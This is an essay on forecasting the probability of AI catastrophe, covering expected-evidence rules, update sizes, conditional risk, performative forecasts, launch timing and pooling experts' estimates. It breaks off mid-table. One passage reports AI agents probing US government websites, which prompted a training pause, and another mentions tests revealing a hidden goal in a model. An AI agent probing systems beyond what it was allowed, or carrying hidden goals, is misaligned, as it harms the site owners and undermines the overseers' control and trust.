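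If a discovery would be bad news, not making it has to be at least slightly good news. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the priest Friedrich Spee, who complained in 1631 that accusers took both fear and calm in prison as proof that a woman was a witch. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith remembers a conversation from 2018 in which someone worried about AI said they would accept empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort. That position breaks the same rule. A worried person can consistently say that a model's good behaviour is almost no evidence of safety, but only if they think dangerous models would rarely get caught. If they expect frequent bad news, they have to become noticeably less worried when it doesn't come.

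### Whether to trust a later self

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's General Reflection Principle requires a person's present opinion to lie within the range of opinions they think they may come to have. *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (van Fraassen, 1995) describes a weather forecaster who says one evening that the chance of rain is 50%, although his own manual implies that every possible set of overnight data will bring the figure below 20% by morning. His evening forecast is defective because it lies outside the range of forecasts he could reach by morning. The principle is weaker than conservation of expected evidence, which requires the present probability to equal the average of the possible future ones, weighted by how likely each is. But it also covers people whose opinions are too vague for exact numbers.

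The usual objection to the reflection principle is that later opinions can be worse. Someone who is afraid of flying may know that a crash will seem much more likely once they are on board, but they shouldn't raise their estimate now. Briggs concludes in *Distorted Reflection* (2009) that the principle applies only to people who are certain they will update correctly on true evidence.

A person who expects to become more worried about AI has to judge, without certainty, whether their later self will be better informed or just frightened. Carlsmith mostly trusts his later self, who will have seen more, and says he would do the same if that self turned out calmer. In 2021 he published a 5% probability of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% probability that people would build the relevant kind of powerful AI by then. If all the risk came from such systems, these figures implied that he would be about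 92% confident of a good outcome once they existed. But when he pictured machines that surpass people in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be more worried than that. He found this problem by checking his estimates against each other, without any news about AI, and soon more than doubled the 5%.

### How likely a credence is to double

The same averaging limits how often a credence can multiply. Suppose your credence is *p* and there is a probability *q* that it will later be at least *k* times as high. Even if it fell to zero in every other case, the average later credence would be at least *q* × *kp*. The average has to be *p*, so

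*q* ≤ 1/*k*.

A forecaster should put at most a 50% chance on their credence doubling, and at most a 10% chance on it rising tenfold. These limits also cover the chance that it ever reaches that level, even if it later falls, because the same reasoning applies to the credence of a forecaster who stops revising the first time it gets there.

The founder of 15.ai, whose figure is under 1%, should therefore be at least 90% confident of never reaching 10%. Carlsmith applies the limit to a much lower figure, 0.00002%, which he takes from the philosopher David Thorstad. Someone with that credence has to be 99.998% sure that no accident, demonstration or argument will ever raise it to 1%. The same limit applies to people who are nearly certain of doom, so someone at 99% should think it at most 10% likely that they will ever drop to 90%.

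Sceptics who are waiting for a particular signal can use the rule too. Suppose someone would raise their probability of AI catastrophe above 1% if a leading scientific journal published the case for AI risk, and thinks there is a 10% chance that one will. Their current probability has to be above 0.1%.

### Predictable rises and falls

A rational person can sometimes predict the direction in which their probability will next change, though people sometimes infer otherwise. Carlsmith showed this in 2023 with an example about GPT-6, then a distant prospect. He supposed an 80% chance that it would be "scary smart", with a 50% probability of doom if it was and 10% if it wasn't. The overall p(doom) is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%, so someone with these probabilities has an 80% chance of raising their estimate to 50% once they learn how smart GPT-6 is.

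| GPT-6 turns out to be | Probability | p(doom) afterwards | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scary smart | 80% | 50% | +8 |
| Not scary smart | 20% | 10% | −32 |

A rise is 80% likely, but the possible fall is four times as large, so the expected change is zero.

In the faulty version, a person says that doom is 20% likely if GPT-6 is scary smart and 10% likely if it isn't. They think there is an 80% chance that it will be, which gives 18% overall. When GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, they jump to 50% instead of 20%. The people in both versions become more worried when an impressive model appears. They differ in the conditional probabilities they held beforehand, and few people who state a p(doom) publish those.

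Forecasts on questions with a deadline often move in one direction through a long run of small changes. Gregory Lewis explains in *Rational predictions often update predictably* that if an event could happen at any time before some date, a forecaster should usually lower the estimate a little as time passes, with a small chance of having to raise it a lot. A commenter under *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* gives the example of predicting whether a ten-sided die, rolled once a day for ten days, will come up zero at least once. The probability starts at 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If no zero comes up, it falls to 61% after one day, 41% after five days, and 10% before the last roll. Each day the probability has a 90% chance of falling, and lowering it is correct because there was also a 10% chance that it would jump to 100%.

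If Hubinger's figure is exactly 10% and the risk is the same every year, then after five safe years the probability of extinction by September 2036 should be about 5%, while the probability of extinction in the ten years after those five would still be 10%. A person who says "10% within a decade" every year may seem to be failing to update, and a person whose figure for 2036 keeps falling may seem to be abandoning their view, although both could hold the same view. Conservation of expected evidence applies to a single fixed claim, and "within the next decade" is a new claim every year.

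The drift can also go upwards. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* describes someone who expects catastrophe unless researchers find a solution to alignment, which could happen at any time. If there is a 10% chance of a solution each year for ten years, that person's p(doom) starts at 35%, climbs each year without a solution, and drops to zero if one arrives. Raising it now to where the trend leads would be a mistake, because the 35% already accounts for the chance that no solution arrives.

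Even without a deadline, a forecaster whose probability isn't 50% should usually expect further small moves in the direction they already lean. Gregory Lewis gives the example of the 2022 French election, when Emmanuel Macron was a 60% favourite. The next piece of news was more likely to help Macron than hurt him, and might move the forecast to 63% if it was good or 54% if it was bad. Those figures average 60% if good news is twice as likely as bad.

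By the same reasoning, someone with a low p(doom) should normally expect to grow less worried, and a sceptic who keeps getting more worried has some reason for suspicion. But there are exceptions, and Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, suggested one to Carlsmith. A boat is 80% likely to be heading for a waterfall, which has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill the crew. If there is no waterfall, the crew will see a sign a mile ahead. Their risk of death is 8% now, and it will probably rise to 10% when no sign appears. Someone who thinks superintelligence is likely and probably safe is in a similar position, provided no one can tell safe superintelligence from dangerous until late. Even so, the figure should rise only slightly. If it jumps to 50% when no sign appears, the person has either learned something else or made a mistake earlier.

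### How much movement is too much

Direction is a poor test of rationality, but the total amount of movement can be informative. Augenblick and Rabin measure uncertainty by *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%, and movement by the sum of the squared changes in a credence. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019), they show that a rational person's expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty:

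E[sum of (*p*ₜ₊₁ − *p*ₜ)²] = E[*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) − *p*_T(1 − *p*_T)],

where *p*₀ is the first credence and *p*_T the last. The proof needs only a little algebra. For a single change from *p* to *p*′, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(*p*′ − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *p*′(1 − *p*′)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *p*′).

Since *p*′ averages out at *p*, the right-hand side averages zero, and the same is true of any series of changes.

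In one example, a person watches two coin tosses and hopes both land heads. Their credence starts at 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the credence drops to 0%, and the movement (the sum of squared changes) is 1/16. If it lands heads, the credence rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, and the movement is 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

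Someone who starts with a p(doom) of 20% and eventually learns the answer should expect the squares of the changes in their estimate to add up to 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 on average. A one-point change adds 0.01² = 0.0001, so that total equals 1,600 one-point changes or 16 ten-point changes.

A single person's record fails the test only if it is extreme. For someone who starts at 50%, the expected movement is 0.25, and a rational person has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 5. Augenblick and Rabin reduce that cutoff to 2.69, but reaching it would still take 269 ten-point changes. They also show that no single record can prove that someone moved too little. A person who has said 10% for years may be ignoring the news, or may have heard nothing that mattered.

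Repeated swings between two probabilities are easier to recognize as a fault. A reader of Carlsmith's essay calculated how likely an ideal reasoner's credence is to swing repeatedly between 20% and 30%. Starting from 20%, it has at most a 2/3 chance of ever reaching 30%, and from there at most a 7/8 chance of ever returning to 20%. Ten full swings therefore have a probability of at most (2/3 × 7/8)¹⁰, or about 0.5%. Someone whose mood about AI goes up and down several times a month isn't behaving like an ideal reasoner, and would do better to report a probability near the middle of the swings than that day's estimate. Grace's sympathetic explanation is that people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once, and different parts come to mind on different days.

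The test is much stronger with many questions. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to forecasts by over 3,000 people on nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified, and forecasters whose predictions moved a lot on one event tended to do the same on others. In large sports betting markets, movement nearly equaled the fall in uncertainty once rapid changes that looked like trading noise were removed. Overreacting to news and forgetting the starting probability both produce too much movement, and the forecasters' excess movement suggests that people who follow AI news closely may make the same mistakes.

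### Thomas Kwa's one-point updates

In *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, the alignment researcher Thomas Kwa imagined a p(doom) that starts at 50% and moves one point up or down at each step until it reaches 0% or 100%. That takes about 0.25 / 0.0001 = 2,500 steps. If the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, the estimate should move by a point nearly five times a week. Kwa expected fewer changes in practice, because some events bring a lot of news at once, but still thought an ideal market price would move by a point in perhaps half of all weeks.

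A critic replied that the result depends on the steps being small. If each step is ten points, 25 steps are enough. In the extreme case, a forecaster gives catastrophe a 50% probability, spread evenly over the ten years, and the only evidence that arrives is the catastrophe itself. The forecast changes by about a tenth of a point in a typical week, and the expected number of weeks with a change of more than a point is 0.5. Kwa's imaginary forecaster and the critic's both satisfy Augenblick and Rabin's identity, but the expected movement comes from thousands of small steps in Kwa's example and mostly from one possible jump in the critic's.

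The average number of steps can also be misleading. A probability that starts at 1% and moves in one-point steps, each as likely to go up as down, takes 99 steps on average to reach 0% or 100%, but half the time it reaches 0% on the first step.

Kwa and the critic later agreed that some reasonable models imply one-point changes in most weeks and others don't. Kwa thought that anyone who learns a lot about AI in an average week could reasonably make many small changes, while the critic was unsure whether this applied to most people. They also agreed that nobody should aim for a quota of changes. One reader's p(doom) was moving by five points every one to three weeks. The reader calculated that someone starting at 50% should expect to make about 100 changes of that size in total, or ten a year. That meant the reader was changing the estimate roughly two to five times too often, unless an unusually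 large share of the evidence was arriving at that time.

### What the published series show

The best-known AI forecasts that change over time are forecasts of dates. Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 model releases, and Metaculus forecasters moved their expected date for general AI earlier around the time of 17 of them. That isn't a suspicious trend, since a fair coin gives at least 17 heads in 30 tosses about 29% of the time.

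The size of shifts in dates is harder to judge, because dates have no fixed scale like 0% to 100%. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values, however wild, could be quite normal for some rational person. To test a series of dates, we also need to know how uncertain the forecaster was at the start. If the possible dates have a standard deviation of ten years, and so a variance of 100, the squared shifts in the expected date should add up to 100 on average by the time general AI arrives. One ten-year shift would give that total, as would a hundred one-year shifts. A commenter under *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* moved their date from around 2050 to between 2030 and 2035 as language models kept improving. That shift of about 18 years would be normal for someone whose initial standard deviation was about 18 years.

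Forecasting sites usually report a median date, which is as likely to be too early as too late. Medians don't obey conservation of expected evidence. Suppose you give general AI a 40% probability of arriving in 2030 and 60% of arriving in 2050. Your median is 2050. If you are about to learn which is right, there is a 40% chance your median moves 20 years earlier and no chance it moves later. The expected date, 2042, has no such bias.

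Drift is easier to check on yes-or-no questions. Scott Alexander once wondered why a wartime forecast on Metaculus fell almost every day, which nobody would expect of a share price. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* examined about 1,000 yes-or-no questions and found that a rise one day was usually followed by a slight fall the next, probably because of noise in questions with few forecasters. Questions with many forecasters showed slight momentum over one day and none over two. This is evidence against a general slowness to update on the site, but it is weak evidence about any one question, a limit noted in the analysis.

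Repeated surveys of experts are weaker evidence about anyone's reasoning than one person's successive forecasts. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters how likely AI was to kill at least a tenth of humanity. Their medians were 0.1% by 2030, 0.88% by 2050 and 2.4% by 2100, all higher than in earlier rounds. Months without a catastrophe would by themselves lower such figures slightly, so something else raised them. But the rule that a person's expected future credence should equal their current one doesn't apply to the median of a group. Suppose three people are each at 10%, with a 90% chance of moving to 11% and a 10% chance of falling to 1%. If their news arrives separately, the median will almost certainly rise, even though each person's expected credence is still 10%. The median can also move because different people answered.

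Stated probabilities can also drift because experts react to one another. Suppose you become a little more worried each time a colleague announces that AI now worries them. If your colleagues are all reacting to the same piece of evidence, you may end up counting it many times, and your probability will then rise steadily. The remedy is to undo some of the rise rather than extrapolate it.

Forecasters who show their working give the most information about why their probabilities change. One forum writer published a p(doom) of 3.38% in 2025 and 17.42% in 2026. Both figures started from an "inside view" calculated from probabilities for eleven reasons why AI might not cause doom. The inside view rose only from 37.5% to 42.22%. In 2025 the writer cut it by more than a factor of ten, partly because earlier predictions of the end of the world had failed and insiders seemed unalarmed. In 2026 the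 writer dropped those two reasons and gave 60% of the weight to the superforecasters' 0.88% and 40% to the inside view.

| | Inside view of 37.5% | Inside view of 42.22% |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 adjustment | 3.38% | about 3.8% |
| 2026 adjustment | 15.5% | 17.42% |

The 3.8% figure assumes the same proportional cut as in 2025. The writer's changed views on the eleven reasons account for at most two points of the 14-point rise, and the change of method accounts for the rest. The writer changed the method mainly because the old one seemed wrong, and partly because company leaders had begun to warn publicly about the danger.

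A person whose 3.38% was sound should have thought a rise to 17.42% at most 19% likely. Something that unlikely happens fairly often, so the rise alone wouldn't prove a fault. But the writer says the earlier adjustment was a mistake, which does. Carlsmith advises saying "oops" in such cases and adopting the better figure, since staying close to a bad estimate for consistency only preserves the error. Without the published working, readers would probably have taken the fivefold rise for a reaction to a frightening year.

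### Looking ahead of the crowd

Yudkowsky once wrote on Facebook that people who reason slightly better than others spend their lives watching the others slowly update in directions they themselves took years before. People who worried early about AI can point to this pattern. Gregory Lewis, who quotes the remark, thinks the pattern is poor evidence of skill.

Lewis imagines ten questions on which a perfectly calibrated crowd says 90% and an overconfident forecaster says 99%. Nine of the events happen, and as the evidence comes in, the crowd moves towards the forecaster on those nine. The forecaster looks ahead of the crowd nine times out of ten, yet has the worse Brier score, 0.196 against 0.180, because the extra penalty on the one miss is larger than the combined gains on the other nine. (Lewis adds the penalties for the event and for its not happening, so his scores are twice those given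 by the formula used earlier.)

AI forecasts often depend on a single question, how fast the technology will advance, so a crowd's movement towards the pessimists on it counts as only one success for them. A commenter on Lewis's essay replied that slow, predictable movement is still some evidence of sluggish forecasters, and guessed that it is about twice as likely if they are sluggish as if they are not. That seems fair, but with a likelihood ratio of 2 the crowd could easily have been right all along. Lewis's test for sluggishness compares first forecasts with later revisions over many questions. If the first forecasts are well calibrated and the revisions become steadily more underconfident, the forecasters are moving too slowly.

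## Probabilities of outcomes that our own choices affect

Few people who state a p(doom) say whether it allows for what humanity will do to prevent the catastrophe. Astronomers, by contrast, estimate the risk of a civilisation-ending asteroid impact as if nobody would act, because asteroids approach Earth whatever people do. Suppose an asteroid has a 50% chance of hitting Earth if nobody acts, and a space agency is almost certain to launch a mission that would almost certainly divert it. The probability of an impact might then be only 1%, but cancelling the mission because 1% is low would raise it back to 50%.

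AI risk has no such baseline. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that without human activity the risk from AI is zero, because people build the AI. A baseline that leaves out only safety work doesn't help either, since companies make their systems more controllable partly to sell them. The reader thought climate change was easier, because people would mostly ignore their emissions if they had no reason to cut them, so we can describe a world without climate policy. A forecaster can still compare the risk from AI under one choice with the risk under another, so the reader went too far in concluding that probabilities are useless for AI risk.

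### Conditional and overall risk

Suppose that governments will either let companies race to build superintelligence or make them slow down. The table uses invented figures.

| | Slowdown 20% likely | Slowdown 80% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if companies race | 30% | 30% |
| Risk if they slow down | 5% | 5% |
| Overall risk | 25% | 10% |

The overall risk is the average of the other two risks, weighted by how likely each choice is, so the first column gives 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%. When a slowdown becomes more likely, the overall risk falls to 10%, although neither choice is any safer. A minister who reads "10%" and decides that the danger no longer justifies a slowdown would raise the risk to 30%. Two forecasters who say 10% and 25% could agree on the risk under each choice and disagree only about how likely a slowdown is politically.

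In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimated the risk of existential catastrophe from all causes over the next century at one in six. This overall figure allowed for the efforts he expected people to make to reduce the risk. With business as usual, he thought the risk would be about twice as high. He gave the overall figure because the business-as-usual one would overstate the chance that a catastrophe actually happens. The overall figure is suitable for a forecast, but someone deciding how much effort to make also needs the business-as-usual figure. One forum user gave both an overall figure and a conditional one for AI, putting the probability that any human will be alive in 100 years at 7%, or 98% if all AI research stopped.

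Even a conditional probability can mislead a government deciding whether to slow AI down. Governments are more likely to slow AI down when it looks dangerous, so a slowdown can be a sign of danger even if it reduces the risk. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and governments would slow AI down with 90% probability if it is hard and 10% if it is easy. Learning that a slowdown had happened would then raise the probability that alignment is hard from 50% to 90%.

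| | No slowdown | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if alignment is hard | 40% | 20% |
| Risk if alignment is easy | 2% | 1% |
| Risk if governments made this choice however hard alignment is | 21% | 10.5% |
| Risk given that governments make this choice | 5.8% | 18.1% |

A slowdown halves the risk in both cases. But the last row makes a slowdown appear to triple the risk, because slowdowns happen mostly in worlds where alignment is hard. A government choosing a policy needs the third row, which shows what its choice would cause. An outsider who knows only that a slowdown has begun should use the last row.

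### Whether people can predict their own decisions

The probability of a slowdown in these tables is one that somebody watching governments would assign. Some philosophers think that a person who is still deciding can't sensibly assign a probability to their own choice, a view expressed by the phrase "deliberation crowds out prediction," which is associated with the philosopher Isaac Levi.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues that a deliberating person shouldn't have credences about her own options, at least not credences that set betting prices and expected values in the usual way. Suppose a president is deciding whether to sign a treaty on AI, and prefers to sign. She should be willing to pay up to $100 for a ticket that pays $100 if she signs, since she can buy the ticket, sign and collect. If her betting price is her credence, she is already certain that she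 will sign. But Levi thinks that to be choosing at all, she must regard both options as serious possibilities. If she is certain that she will sign, signing is her only option, and the rules of rational choice have no alternatives to rule out.

Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that credences about one's own choices have no use. To decide, the president compares how well things would go if she signed with how well they would go if she didn't, and neither calculation uses the probability that she will sign.

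Wlodek Rabinowicz objected to the betting argument. He replied that if the president has any doubt that she will sign after buying the ticket, she may refuse to pay close to $100 for it, because she could lose the whole price and stands to gain almost nothing. Levi answered that buying the ticket and signing is a single option fully under her control. If she doubts that she will sign, he said, she is predicting her behaviour rather than deciding what to do.

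James Joyce also holds that a deliberating person can have credences about her own acts. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* attributes his disagreement with Levi's side largely to different uses of words such as "intention", "prediction" and "belief", and finds that the two sides agree in substance. In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price also attribute some of the dispute to terminology, but they think Levi's thesis has a valid core. *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) rejects the main arguments for the thesis and suggests several uses for credences about one's own options.

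Pamela Hieronymi's reply, in *Prediction and Decision* (2026), is the most useful one for AI. It describes someone whose best friend is sure they will decide to adopt a child. The person trusts the friend and is sure too, but hasn't yet weighed the reasons and still has to make the decision. So a decision has a point if the outcome depends on it, even when the outcome is certain. Hieronymi's example of an uncertain outcome that doesn't depend on a decision is a genetic condition with a 30% chance of becoming fatal whatever the patient does, so the patient can only plan around it.

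A p(doom) doesn't indicate how much the outcome depends on anyone's decisions, so a high one isn't by itself a reason to give up, nor a low one a reason to relax. People sometimes draw those conclusions because they treat the number like the probability of having inherited a genetic condition, which no decision can change. There is reason to act on a 90% risk if a treaty would cut it to 10%, but not on a 2% risk that nothing could change.

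Levi's thesis also applies to less of p(doom) than it seems to. An outside forecaster can easily give a probability to a slowdown. Amodei's 25% is a harder case, since he runs Anthropic and some of the risk depends on his own decisions. When he decides whether to release a model, he needs the risk if he releases it and the risk if he doesn't, and estimating his own choice adds nothing. But he has to predict what rival companies, governments and his own successors will do, because he doesn't make those choices. Similarly, a minister decides how to vote but has to predict how colleagues will vote, and can only guess what the next government will do with the law.

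Rabinowicz's doubt about following through also applies to AI laboratories. A laboratory may promise to stop if tests reveal a hidden goal in its model, yet doubt that it would keep the promise with a rival a month behind. That doubt is a reason to give an outside body the power to stop the work.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A published p(doom) can affect what people do. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank charges a high interest rate to a borrower it thinks is likely to default, which makes default more likely. A forecast of AI catastrophe could similarly be self-fulfilling if it convinced each company that its rivals would build superintelligence anyway and that it might as well race.

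It could also be self-defeating. Suppose that the risk would be 40% without any warning, and that every 10 points of published risk frighten governments into safeguards that remove 6 points. If forecasters publish *p*, the risk becomes

0.40 − 0.6*p*.

If the published forecast is 40%, people who believe it reduce the risk to 16%, so the forecast is wrong. A forecast of 16% would reassure them, and the risk would then be about 30%. The only forecast that remains correct after people react to it is 25%, the solution of *p* = 0.40 − 0.6*p*, which is called a fixed point.

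A forecaster who kept revising the figure to match the risk that the last one had produced would publish 40%, 16%, 30%, 22%, 27% and so on, approaching 25%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that statistical models converge in this way when engineers repeatedly retrain them on data that the models' own predictions have influenced, provided, among other conditions, that the outcome doesn't react too strongly. If every 10 points of published risk removed more than 10 points of real risk, the revisions in this example would swing further and further apart. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the convergence result to a broad class of algorithms that learn as they go. All of these methods learn from outcomes, such as whether a bank's thousands of borrowers repaid their loans. Someone forecasting extinction has no such record and has to work out in advance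 how governments will react.

The most accurate forecast may not have the best effects. In the example, publishing 60% would be false but would cut the risk to 4%. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes wanting a prediction to be accurate from wanting it to influence events, and notes that doctors often predict an illness in order to prevent it. A doctor can influence a patient and still be honest by stating the condition, as in "40% if you keep smoking". Similarly, a forecast of "40% unless governments act" is still correct if governments act. Stating the condition also removes the temptation to exaggerate, a tactic that would probably work only once.

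A scoring rule can reward a false forecast when the forecast affects the outcome. The earlier proof that the Brier score rewards honesty assumed that the forecast doesn't change the event. In a simplified version of an example from Perdomo and colleagues, with invented numbers, a coin lands heads with probability 0.6 + 0.2*p* if the forecaster says *p*. The honest forecast is 75%, the fixed point at which the forecast matches the probability it produces, and its expected penalty is 0.188. A forecaster who says 83% makes heads about 77% likely and expects a penalty of 0.183, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that the problem nearly disappears in a prediction market where each trader has little influence, since the market's forecast then ends up close to a fixed point. A trader who can barely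 move the price has little to gain from steering events. A famous scientist's p(doom) might influence a government, so the temptation to steer events is greater.

### Whether a pause counts against an earlier high estimate

In September 2026 the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Earlier that month, Amodei had called for the industry to slow down in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. If more companies stop and no catastrophe follows, critics will probably say that people who gave high estimates of the risk were wrong.

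If AI companies slow down and no catastrophe happens, whether forecasters were wrong depends on what they estimated. An estimate of 30% risk "if companies race" isn't tested if they stop racing. An overall estimate of 25% already included some chance of a slowdown, and survival counts against it, but only weakly, since any single outcome is weak evidence. Someone who was nearly certain that no company would ever pause was wrong about companies, and should lower their p(doom) if it relied on that belief.

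The effect of a pause on p(doom) also depends on the reasons for it. In the first table, raising the probability of a slowdown from 20% to 50% would lower the overall risk from 25% to 17.5%. But if the change were caused by alarming behaviour by AI agents that also raised the risk to 45% with a race and 10% with a slowdown, the overall risk would rise to 27.5%. A pause prompted by such behaviour is therefore consistent with a higher p(doom). A pause by one company is also weak evidence of a general slowdown, since its competitors can carry on.

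OpenAI reportedly paused because of a particular incident, and it might have reacted the same way if nobody had ever stated a p(doom). The pause therefore also doesn't show that warnings about extinction are self-defeating.

### Risk as a function of the launch date

A pause is worth more if the risk falls quickly while it lasts. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) includes this in a model where the probability of catastrophe depends on when humanity launches superintelligence. He argues that not building it is also unsafe, since about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

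His simplest calculation assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence reduced everyone's risk of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true when *x* is below about 97%.

The choice is usually between launching now and launching later, after more safety research. Bostrom supposes that the risk starts at some level and falls by a fixed percentage each year. Let *r* be the rate of that fall, *m*₀ the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). To maximise the life expectancy of people now alive, humanity should wait until the risk of launching has fallen to

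(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

and launch at once if it is already lower. Beyond that point, waiting costs more lives through ordinary deaths than it saves through safety. The table applies his formula to a starting risk of 50%.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best time to wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

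All four rows begin with the same p(doom), but the best decision ranges from launching immediately to waiting nearly a decade. The speed of safety progress matters at least as much as the starting risk, but hardly anyone who states a p(doom) also estimates that speed. The model also assigns no probability to humanity's choice of date, which is how Levi and Spohn think a deliberator should reason.

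Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing, often for months or a few years. If safety tests are available, he recommends a rule based on their results instead of a fixed date.

Bostrom's conclusions depend heavily on whose interests count. His model includes only people now alive, and the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* sets aside the question of how to minimise existential risk for all future generations. Greaves's definition of existential catastrophe includes the value of those generations, and counting them could justify much longer delays. One critic noted that, by the same arithmetic, killing 97% of people would be acceptable if the remaining 3% got 1,400 years each, since the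 average would be 42 years (0.03 × 1,400). That is a strong objection to using average life expectancy as the only standard, but it doesn't affect Bostrom's treatment of risk as dependent on the choice.

He also admits that nobody controls the launch date. A badly designed pause could drive the work underground or into military projects, and a pause that comes too early could make people less willing to stop when a pause would help. If calls for a pause are ignored and no catastrophe happens, he thinks the public may stop believing those who gave the warning, even if they were right about the risk.

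## Averaging different people's probabilities

A government that wants to know the risk from AI will usually ask more than one person, and somebody then has to combine their estimates into one. A formula for doing this is called an opinion pooling rule. If five people give AI catastrophe probabilities of 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%, three common rules give different answers.

| Rule | Method | Result |
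|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, or linear pooling | Add the probabilities and divide by five | 23% |
| Median | Take the middle forecast | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds, or geometric pooling | Multiply the five odds, take the fifth root and convert back | 6% |

In the last row, the odds are 1 to 999, 1 to 99, 1 to 19, 1 to 4 and 9 to 1. Their product is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, and its fifth root is 0.065, which corresponds to a probability of 6.1%. A minister who would restrict AI if the risk were above 10% would restrict it based on the mean but not based on the other two.

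The rules differ in how much a single extreme forecaster can change the result.

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 23% | 5% | 6% |
| The 90% forecaster switches to 21% | 9% | 5% | 3% |
| The 0.1% forecaster switches to one in a billion | 23% | 5% | 0.4% |

The 90% forecaster contributes 18 of the mean's 23 percentage points. The geometric mean is as sensitive to tiny probabilities here as it was in Bates's simulation, and a single answer of 0% makes it zero whatever the other four people answer. In the survey data behind *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), AI researchers' answers range from 0% to 100%, so the geometric mean of odds is undefined.

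### What each rule preserves

Linear pooling treats each event separately. The pooled probability of extinction depends only on people's probabilities of extinction, and the pooled figures still add up correctly, so the mean for extinction plus the mean for disempowerment without extinction equals the mean for either. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, explain the classic result that, with at least three possible outcomes, a pooling rule must be an arithmetic mean, possibly weighted, if it meets three conditions. Its pooled figures always obey the probability axioms, its pooled probability of an event depends only on the individual probabilities of that event, and when everyone has identical opinions, it returns those opinions.

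Geometric pooling lacks this property, so its result can depend on how finely we divide the outcomes. Suppose one person gives extinction 10% and disempowerment 40%, and another gives them 40% and 10%, so both give catastrophe 50%. If we pool over three outcomes (extinction, disempowerment and neither), the geometric means are √(0.1 × 0.4) = 0.2 for each kind of catastrophe and 0.5 for neither. Rescaling them to add up to 1 makes the probability of catastrophe 0.4/0.9, or about 44%.

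Medians can break the axioms of probability. If three people each give 80% to a different one of three outcomes and 10% to each of the other two, the median for every outcome is 10%, so the three medians add up to 30% instead of 100%.

Geometric pooling has a different advantage, which is that when people agree on how strongly some evidence bears on a claim, they can update before or after pooling and get the same result. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity, and Genest and Zidek (1986) discuss it in their critical review *Combining Probability Distributions*. Suppose all five forecasters see evidence that is twice as likely if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Their pooled odds of catastrophe double whether they update before or after pooling.

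| | Update first, then pool | Pool first, then update |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 28% | 38% |
| Median | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 11.6% | 11.6% |

The median also passes here, because doubling everyone's odds leaves the same person in the middle. The mean fails because updating the pooled figure implicitly gives more weight to the forecasters who had found the evidence more likely, whereas averaging the five updated forecasts keeps the original equal weights. Here the pessimist gains weight, having expected bad news.

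Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2015), in *Groupthink*, argue that a group whose members share values but differ in opinion should update its pooled credences as a single person would, or else a bookmaker can exploit it. Suppose the five forecasts are about whether someone will build superintelligence by 2035, so that bets can be settled, and that some evidence may turn up which is 40% likely if someone will and 20% likely if nobody will. A committee that always uses the mean of its members' forecasts would pay a bookmaker $37.69 now for a ticket worth $100 if someone builds it, with a full refund if the evidence doesn't turn up. If the evidence does turn up, the members update, their mean becomes 28%, and the committee will sell the ticket back for $27.95, a loss of about $9.73. The bookmaker also sells the committee a ticket that pays $9.73 if the evidence turns up. The committee thinks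 this is 24.6% likely and pays $2.40, so it loses $2.40 overall whether or not the evidence turns up.

Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak examine two kinds of rule that avoid the problem. One is geometric averaging. Under the other, the group adopts a fixed set of starting credences and updates those, regardless of what its members later think.

### Pooling two risks at once

Linear pooling can also make two events dependent even when everyone whose probabilities are pooled considers them independent. Suppose two people estimate the probability that the safeguards at each of two companies will fail, and both regard the failures as independent. The optimist gives each failure 10% and the pessimist gives each 90%.

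| | Optimist | Pessimist | Mean | Geometric pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
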